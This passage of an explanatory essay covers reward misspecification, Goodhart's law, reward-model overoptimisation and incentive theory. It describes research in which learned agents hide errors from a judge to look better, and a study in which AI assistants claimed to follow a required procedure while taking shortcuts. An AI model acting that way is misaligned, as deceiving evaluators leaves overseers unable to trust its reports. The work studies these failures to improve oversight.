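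- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that it looks better and the judge overestimates it more;
- *overjustification* if E⁻ and J are both lower, so that the judge underestimates it less but the real result is worse.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan what comes next, but she reports for the whole hour. The adviser ends up better informed, but the time is poorly used.

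Now take a policy that looks best but isn't, and compare it with one that is best but doesn't look it. If each state produces one fixed observation, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that, for any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The result doesn't apply when every policy that looks best is also best, and it doesn't determine how large the loss will be.

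"Deceptive" is a strong word for this, since the definition requires no intention to deceive. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, a policy hides bad luck it had no control over. Trial and error can produce such a policy whenever hiding failures earns better feedback.

### Four software installations

Lang and colleagues used simulated judges and two tiny installation tasks to test two learners, one that ignores the limits of the judge's view and one that models them correctly. In the first task, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. In the second task, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log,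 which the judge would rather not read.

| Second package and chance of success | Judge's belief if the log doesn't mention it | Judge's view ignored | Judge's view modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Installs, hiding errors | Installs, hiding errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Installs openly | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it installed quietly | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
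| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it installed quietly | Installs with the long log | Installs quietly (best) |

In the first case, installing CUDA openly has an average return of 3.5. Hiding the errors lowers this to 3.0, because the judge dislikes hidden failures, but raises the apparent return to 4.5, because she thinks there is an even chance that the agent stopped before trying CUDA. Hiding errors to look better in this way is called deceptive inflation. In the second case, CUDA is unlikely to work, and the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But the judge is so suspicious of a short log that she estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. She correctly estimates the return from an open attempt at −2.5, so the agent engages in overjustification by making an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

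Modelling the judge's view gave the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first case because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Feedback can determine only the average value of these two kinds of success, so the learner may overvalue the kind with hidden errors. Lang and colleagues note that the second case has the same ambiguity and attribute its good result to luck, so the real evidence for the method is the two NumPy cases.

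NumPy also has a pair of sequences that look alike, namely a quiet success and stopping after Python. The ambiguity vanishes here because of im Γ. Returns are sums of rewards for states, and stopping after Python passes only through states whose rewards also count towards other runs. The learner can therefore work out its return from three runs that the judge recognises without doubt:

stopping after Python = (Python, then a visible NumPy failure) + (doing nothing) − (a visible NumPy failure without Python)

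The two failures cancel out. Once the learner has the correct value for stopping, the judge's average for the short log gives the value of a quiet success.

These experiments were a proof of concept, with 28 pairs of distinct sequences and a learner that was given the simulated judge's exact choice probabilities and exact beliefs. They still show that correcting the model of the judge and removing the ambiguity are separate tasks. Lang and colleagues give an example in which doing only the first can make the policy worse, because some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than taking the judge's view at face value.

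### How much anyone has to know about the judge

The correction depends on knowing B. Suppose the photographer's true values are 12 for a private backup and −2 for a public upload, and she has judged some visibly private backups. The learner assumes that when she sees the unexplained message, she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If she actually thinks a private backup is 51 per cent likely, the learner calculates −1.72 for a public upload instead of −2. If she thinks it is 80 per cent likely, the learner calculates 6.4 and would choose publishing her pictures over a failed backup.

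Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there was no ambiguity to begin with. The 51 per cent case is an example. But the size of the effect depends on the belief matrix, and the theorem does not guarantee this when a judge's beliefs are badly misunderstood.

Their judges are also Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose at random but favour the better option more strongly as the gap between the options grows. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow this rule exactly, but they call the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The assumption helps the learner because a judge who always picked the option she thought better would reveal only the order of her expected returns, and the calculation for the photographer also needs the gaps between them.

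A real computer has an enormous number of possible states, and no judge has a probability for every sequence of them. The assumption of finitely many states hides this problem, though the assumption itself seems less worrying. At the other extreme, a judge who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences would give correct feedback on average even if she saw nothing, but nobody is in that position when training a new system.

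Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, the high-level properties a person cares about. The return is a weighted sum of how strongly each feature is present in an outcome. The judge uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths she believes are present. They mention an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Anyone who knew of this mistake could interpret the viewers' approval as approval of grasping.

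In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, which can have four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but has a vulnerability she doesn't notice, and she sees no vulnerabilities in the others. How she weighs vulnerabilities therefore can't be inferred from her ratings, which are even compatible with a return function that rewards them. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability she does notice solves this. If she believes one piece is valid and another is valid with a vulnerability, the difference between her ratings is the weight she gives to vulnerabilities. She still misjudges the first vulnerable piece, but this does no harm as long as the learner accounts for what she missed.

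Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the extra observation. In another of their examples, the aim is to write stories for a child who has never been shown a scary one. Her taste for scariness is still identifiable if it is known to be the exact opposite of her taste for moral lessons. This works only if the assumption is true, which can't be checked from her ratings of the stories she has seen.

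Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the judge's beliefs exactly. The learner can instead use a model that covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one can. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, the learner can infer the right returns from it. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so making it more flexible to ensure coverage can bring the original problem back. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply the features and the judge's beliefs about them, but this proposal is theoretical, and their proofs don't show that such models would cover what real evaluators believe.

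### Reading the answer without seeing the work

Sometimes the hidden part is the procedure. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied AI assistants told to follow a particular method, such as opening each of fifty files individually. An assistant might agree and then process all the files in one batch. The batch appears in the log of its tool calls, but a person who reads only its messages doesn't see it.

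Nine people read only the text from such sessions, without knowing which assistants had complied. They correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions, and agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement). This fits the idea that the two procedures look alike in text. But random guessing would usually get some sessions right, so the raters may have tended to assume that the assistants hadn't complied. That would also make the kappa harder to interpret, since it can be low even when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

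Shin uses the data-processing inequality to argue that no reader, human or machine, can detect the gap from text alone. But the inequality doesn't determine how much the text reveals about the procedure, and language models acting as auditors recovered 40 per cent, with the best recovering 60 per cent. The abstract ends with a more cautious claim, that the gap is "not reliably recoverable from words alone".

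Shin also claims to prove that the gap is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour. A judge who can't see the procedure gives an assistant no reason to follow it, but the experiments suggest that the assistant must also have a shortcut available. Under the default instructions, none of six models followed the required procedure in any of 60 sessions. When Shin removed the tools that let them delegate the work, compliance rose to about 75 per cent. The models also complied 97 per cent of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail.

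The study has a single author, and its compliance rates may not hold for current assistants because it tested older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Its practical suggestion, that auditors read the log of tool calls alongside the answer, doesn't depend on those rates. The log records whether the assistant opened the files one by one, so an auditor can tell apart two sessions that look the same in text.

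## What happens when the highest scorers are selected

Suppose a foundation funds the few research proposals that its referees score highest. Even if nobody rewrites a proposal to please the referees, the winning projects will, on average, turn out worse than their scores suggest.

Write P = V + X, where V is how good a project really is, P is its score and X is the referee's error. Count all three from their averages, so that 0 means average, and suppose that V and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with variances σ_V² and σ_X². The expected value of a project with score p is then

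E[V | P = p] = p × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

This follows from the remainder V − kP, where k is the fraction. The remainder's covariance with the score is Cov(V, P) − k Var(P) = σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0. Two jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages 0 at every score, and V averages kp when the score is p.

If the two variances are equal, k is ½ and a score of 4 predicts a value of 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A higher score still predicts a better project, so selecting the highest scorers helps, but on average their values will be lower than their scores.

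Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average, because a lucky error probably helped it rank first. With 64 proposals and both variances equal to 1, the top score averages about 3.3, while the true value of that project averages about 1.7.

If all the scores are equally noisy, multiplying each by k corrects the expectation without changing the ranking. If they aren't, the correction can change the winner. Suppose a hurried referee, whose errors vary as much as the projects do, gives one proposal a 4, and a careful referee with a quarter of that error variance gives another a 3. The first proposal's expected value is 4 × ½ = 2 and the second's is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so the foundation should fund the second.

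### Errors with heavy tails

The constant discount depends on the normal distribution, especially on how quickly very large values become rare in its tails. Suppose the foundation has 10,000 proposals, both variances are 1, and a typing error adds 100 points to one score in 1,000.

| Proposals funded | Average value of the funded projects |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 |
| Top 500 | about 1.4 |
| Top 100 | about 1.7 |
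| Top 10 | about 0 |

Being more selective helps at first. But the ten highest scores are almost certainly the ten typing errors. Those errors occurred at random, so if the foundation picks only those ten proposals, it does no better than drawing lots.

A typing error of fixed size only crudely approximates a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) as x grows. Financial returns are a well-known example.

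Suppose a project needs a total of 8 to win. If V and X both have normal densities proportional to e^(−x²/2), V = 4, X = 4 is nearly nine million times as likely as V = 0, X = 8. If both densities fall like e^(−√x) instead, V = 0, X = 8 is about three times as likely as V = 4, X = 4, and for a total of 200, V = 0, X = 200 is about 350 times as likely as V = 100, X = 100. An extreme total then usually comes mostly from one of the two variables, and if only the error has a heavy tail, it nearly always comes from the error.

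Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selection can achieve nothing at all in the limit. As the threshold t rises, E[V | P ≥ t] returns to E[V], its average without selection, if V and X are independent and three conditions hold:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. For two independent errors, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2, so a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error.
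- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^q × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 for some q > 1.

The proof splits the possible values of V into ranges. Among ordinary values, a good project needs a slightly smaller error than a bad one to reach t, but the tail of X is so flat that this hardly improves the good project's chances. A project with a fairly high V would also need a fairly high X, and that combination is rarer than one enormous error. A project could also reach t almost entirely through V, but V's lighter tail makes this much rarer than an error of the same size.

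The opposite happens if X has a light enough tail that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. The expected value of V among the selected projects then grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided V is independent of X and has no upper limit. Calling the bad case "catastrophic" is misleading, because the foundation still gets average projects and wastes only its referees' time.

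### No, benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished two forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between value and score among the top scorers. In the weak form the correlation is near zero and over-optimisation is useless, while in the strong form it is negative and over-optimisation is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form and based the definitions mainly on the expected value. In their definitions, m is the threshold, which rises towards the highest possible score, and V_max and V_min are the upper and lower ends of the range of V, either of which may be infinite.

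| Case | Corr(V, P \| P > m) | E[V \| P > m] |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Above 0 for all m beyond some m₀ | Tends to V_max |
| Benign | Tends to 0 | Tends to V_max |
| Weak | No condition | Below some level l < V_max for all m beyond some m₀ |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to V_min |

The first two definitions overlap because a correlation can stay above 0 while tending to it, as it does when V and X are independent and normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi count that case as benign. The strong case normally also meets the definition of weak. The two papers label some cases differently. When heavy-tailed error sends the expected value back to its average, the correlation can be negative on the way, which makes the case strong by the older definition. It is only weak by the newer one, because the expected value stays above its minimum.

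El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several distributions that show where the differences come from. Suppose V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so projects that pass a high threshold exceed it by the same average margin whether they needed a large error or a smaller one to reach it. Beyond a certain threshold, the score therefore has no correlation with V, and the expected value levels off.

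Now let the error follow a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−3.5). A larger error then also overshoots by more. For a high threshold m, projects of value v that pass it have an average score of

m + (m − v)/1.5.

With m = 10, worthless projects score 16.7 on average and perfect ones 16, so among the winners a higher score suggests lower value. The expected value rises at first and then falls back to ½. But if V has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, and the highest scores are excellent evidence of value.

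El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed error it can be harmful to select a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. For a correlation of 0.9, this is nearly half of the candidates. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the distributions. In one of their own examples, where V also follows a power law, the harm begins only when the fraction selected falls to about one in four million, whereas the formula gives about one in 256.

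### When the error depends on the value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the value, which seems unrealistic. A referee may judge ordinary proposals well but be badly wrong about grand ones that can't work. Kwa and colleagues accept that real proxies seem to violate the assumption, and give an example that shows how fragile the good results are without it.

Suppose the true value V of a project is normally distributed with variance 1, and the measure is V plus an independent normal error with variance 4. Stricter selection then raises the expected V without limit. Now remove the error from every project with V above 1 or below −1. The measure becomes more accurate, but the highest scores now go to middling projects with large positive errors, because exceptional projects no longer have errors to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the expected V then tends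 to 0. It actually tends to 1, because middling projects with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but they are right that V stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the formula for the expected value becomes

E[V | P = p] = p × (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

They assume that V varies more than the error, which keeps the numerator positive, and conclude that the case remains benign whatever the covariance. A negative covariance can even help. If V has variance 4, the error has variance 1 and the covariance c is −1.5, the multiplier is 1.25, so a high score understates the value.

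But their conclusion depends on the assumption about the variances. If they are swapped, so that V has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, the multiplier becomes −0.5/2 = −0.25. A score of 4 now predicts a value of −1, and stricter selection keeps lowering the expected value. So light tails don't prevent this failure if the error is large and tends to favour bad options.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, V is exponentially distributed, so its minimum is 0. The error has a power-law tail, and the least valuable options have the largest errors. The expected value above a threshold m is then roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger for lighter tails. This is a strong case of Goodhart's law because the expected value tends to its minimum as m rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because a given large error then goes with an even lower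 value. When the error is independent of V, a lighter tail has the opposite effect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, these worse options increasingly dominate the top scores, and the expected value of V among those selected tends to minus infinity. Checking only the average and variance of the error would not reveal the problem.

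In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This claim goes further than the theorems, which establish only what happens under particular distributions. Nobody has measured how common those distributions are among the proxies people use.

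### Best-of-n sampling

Keeping whichever of a language model's n answers the reward model scores highest, known as best-of-n sampling, is selection of this kind. The usual measure of how much this changes the model's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the original policy π₀,

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the policies are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

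The KL divergence of best-of-n can be worked out exactly if no two answers have the same score. Let u be the fraction of the original model's answers that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has the density n u^(n−1), under which log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

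For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Because it grows so slowly with n, best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimisation. OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per request to match that. But a small amount can be enough. The best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

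### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers using reinforcement learning usually penalize a model for moving too far from the original model, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. They hope this will limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

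Suppose one in t³ of a model's answers scores above t, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that produces such answers 1 per cent of the time raises the average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times also raises the average by about 10 or more, but its divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the high scores are due to error, V hardly changes under either policy, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With a light tail, where one in e^t answers scores above t, each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

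The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is very large, a policy trained this way gains more from making its rare high-scoring errors more extreme than from keeping its other answers good. Capping the reward prevents this but can cause other problems. For example, a trading program whose reward counts profits and losses only up to a cap would have no reason to avoid a gigantic loss.

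Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one sample was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, but in these two models they didn't find the extreme scores, reachable with little KL divergence, that the theorem requires.

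Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y), which gives a far heavier penalty than KL for making a very rare answer much more common. In the example above, the penalty would be about 11.5 nats for the first policy and about 16 for the second, so getting the gain from further out in the tail no longer reduces the penalty. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the reward for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy closer to the target than a KL penalty did.

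Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. In the example, best-of-64 would produce a score above 1,000 at most 64 times in a billion. Zhang and colleagues show that if the chance of a reward above t falls like e^(−t^θ), the average reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Limiting the score doesn't guarantee value, because with enough answers to choose from, the winning score can still be mostly error.

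### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

This is hard to measure with people, because detecting small changes in quality takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the target. They used it to generate 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these, and optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies.

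The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain R in gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the fitted gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its curve for n above 1,000 was a prediction.

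Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for all sizes. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

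In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then rise steadily with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to such noise, but think the gold score fell mostly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring longer answers after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in open reward models, think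 the error must depend on the value, though they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The gold model made the experiment affordable, but its judgements were correct by definition, so the curves don't include the harm that comes from people approving answers that only look good.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for the formula's logarithm.

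However, selecting harder on an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and argues that the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. It draws on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which sets out when selecting harder must eventually lower the true reward. Depending on the conditions, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

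Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most about

σ√(2 min{K, log M}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among the original answers. (The exact bound also includes a factor for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new request.)

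Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy that stays within K nats of the original can gain at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the rise with √K in the 2022 curves. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of those 2M. In this model, a thousand comparisons allow about 70 per cent of the gain that a million do.

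The theory explains why the true reward rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, and maximising that never lowers the true reward on average. A fall can happen only if the reward model makes worse use of its data than the ideal proxy does.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the gold score, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M fitted about as well, at 99.0 per cent, and the difference was not statistically distinguishable. For the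 larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M when the labels contained no noise.

The evidence for slow growth is therefore good, but the exact formula is less certain. The experiments used no human judges and didn't train a language model against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

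## What happens when effort moves towards what is scored

A foundation doesn't change proposals by funding the ones that score highest, but applicants who know how the referees score can rewrite theirs to earn more points. They can cut whatever earns no points, such as a careful check of the method, and spend the time on what does. The projects may then get worse even if the scores contain no noise.

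Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants something done and an agent does the work. Most early models gave the agent a single task. Incentive pay made him work harder at it, and the main drawback was that his pay now depended partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave him several tasks, so pay for one could draw him away from the others. They had in mind a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to drill the basic skills tested at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

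### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ hours on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Her work brings the school a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and costs her C(t₁, t₂) in effort. The school pays her a fixed wage plus α for each point on the test. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefit of one more hour on each task, and C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ for the second derivatives of the cost. C₁₂, for instance, is how much an extra hour on basic skills raises the cost of a further hour on thinking. If she does some of both, the best bonus rate is

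α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the test.

The denominator reflects the older trade-off, in which a noisier test calls for a smaller bonus. The numerator accounts for the second task, teaching thinking skills. Nobody pays the teacher for this, so she does it only until another hour would be a burden. Each extra hour on basic skills makes her stop C₁₂/C₂₂ hours sooner, and each hour lost was worth B₂. The numerator is therefore the value of an extra hour on basic skills minus the value of the teaching it displaces.

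Suppose an hour spent on basic skills is worth 3, an hour spent on thinking is worth 4, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking. If the test has no random error, the best rate of pay for scores is 3 − ½ × 4 = 1. If thinking is worth 8, the formula gives −1, and the school should pay less for higher scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best rate may then be zero, however reliable the measure is, if the agent can lower the measured result with no loss to himself.

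The best bonus depends on the sign of C₁₂. If work on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for basic skills alone. So a test that leaves out half of what a school wants may still be a good basis for pay, depending on whether the two halves compete for the teacher's time.

Tasks compete most for a worker's time when she cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. Any bonus for one task, however small, then draws all her time to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why people who hire a builder for their home seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to verify. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. A bonus for finishing on time would draw all his hours to speed,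 and the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care.

With a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask the builder to divide his time between speed and care as she wants. If she pays a bonus for speed, he spends no time on care and she gets nothing of value. If she penalizes speed, he spends no time on it and works fewer hours overall. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The argument assumes that he works willingly without a bonus and follows her wishes when he is indifferent, which may not hold for some builders.

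An employer can also rearrange the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. Ownership can have a similar effect. Fast-food franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, which a salaried manager with a sales bonus would lack.

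A company can also compensate for a poorly measured goal through its choice of manager. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers a firm that wants both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. The firm may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, because it can then tie his pay strongly to profit without distorting how he divides resources. Strong financial incentives in such a firm would therefore not show that its social mission was insincere.

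### The angle between proxy and target

How much a bonus can achieve depends on how closely the proxy points in the direction of the target. The economist George Baker made this precise, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version. An agent chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂, at a cost to himself of ½a₁² + ½a₂². Leaving out noise,

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

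If the agent earns b for each unit of P, he chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. His effort follows the direction of g, whatever f is. Write f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |f| and |g| for the lengths of the two vectors. The net gain, which is V minus the cost of the effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², and it is largest at

b = f·g / |g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g.

Substituting this rate into the net gain gives ½|f|² cos²θ. Paying for V itself would give ½|f|², so cos²θ is the largest share of that gain that paying for the proxy can achieve. This share is 1 at 0°, ½ at 45° and 0 at 90°. Beyond 90°, raising the proxy lowers the target, so the best bonus rate is negative.

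For example, let V = a₁ + a₂ and P = a₁. The angle is 45° and the best rate is 1, which gives a net gain of ½ out of a possible 1. At a rate of 2 the net gain is zero, and above that the principal and agent together would be better off with no bonus. The agent puts no effort into a₂ at any of these rates. The harm from a high rate comes from excessive effort on a₁, because in Gibbons's cost function effort on one action doesn't make the other harder. If it did, a bonus could also reduce a₂ below what the agent would have done without one.

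Correlation is a poor substitute for this angle. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager paid by earnings has no reason to make investments that pay off after he leaves. As Gibbons explains Baker's argument, a good performance measure induces valuable actions, and a high correlation with the target doesn't guarantee that. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes a measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

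### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The same gaps appear when the agent is a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't foresee every circumstance, writing more down takes effort, and they don't know how to express some things in a usable form. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, so a court will assume the peas were meant to be edible. An AI system has no such help unless somebody builds it in.

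*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses what happens when a system optimises an incomplete objective without ever stopping. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and the target V rises with each of them. Raising any attribute takes more resources, and a state is feasible only if the resources it needs stay within a fixed limit. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

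If the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were higher. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

Neth notes that this proof never uses the assumption that the target rises with the attributes in the proxy, so it also covers proxies chosen only for their correlation with the target. If the target is V = x, the proxy is P = y, and x and y compete for resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however closely they were correlated before.

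Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. V is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, so V is 18, and its proxy is revenue plus engagement. Maximizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to 0, so V falls to about 14.1.

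Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the damage has no limit. Their condition concerns the set of feasible states where the value V is at least u, ignoring for now any lower limits on the attributes. This set must be compact for every u, which means it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes V down to u or lower, provided some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

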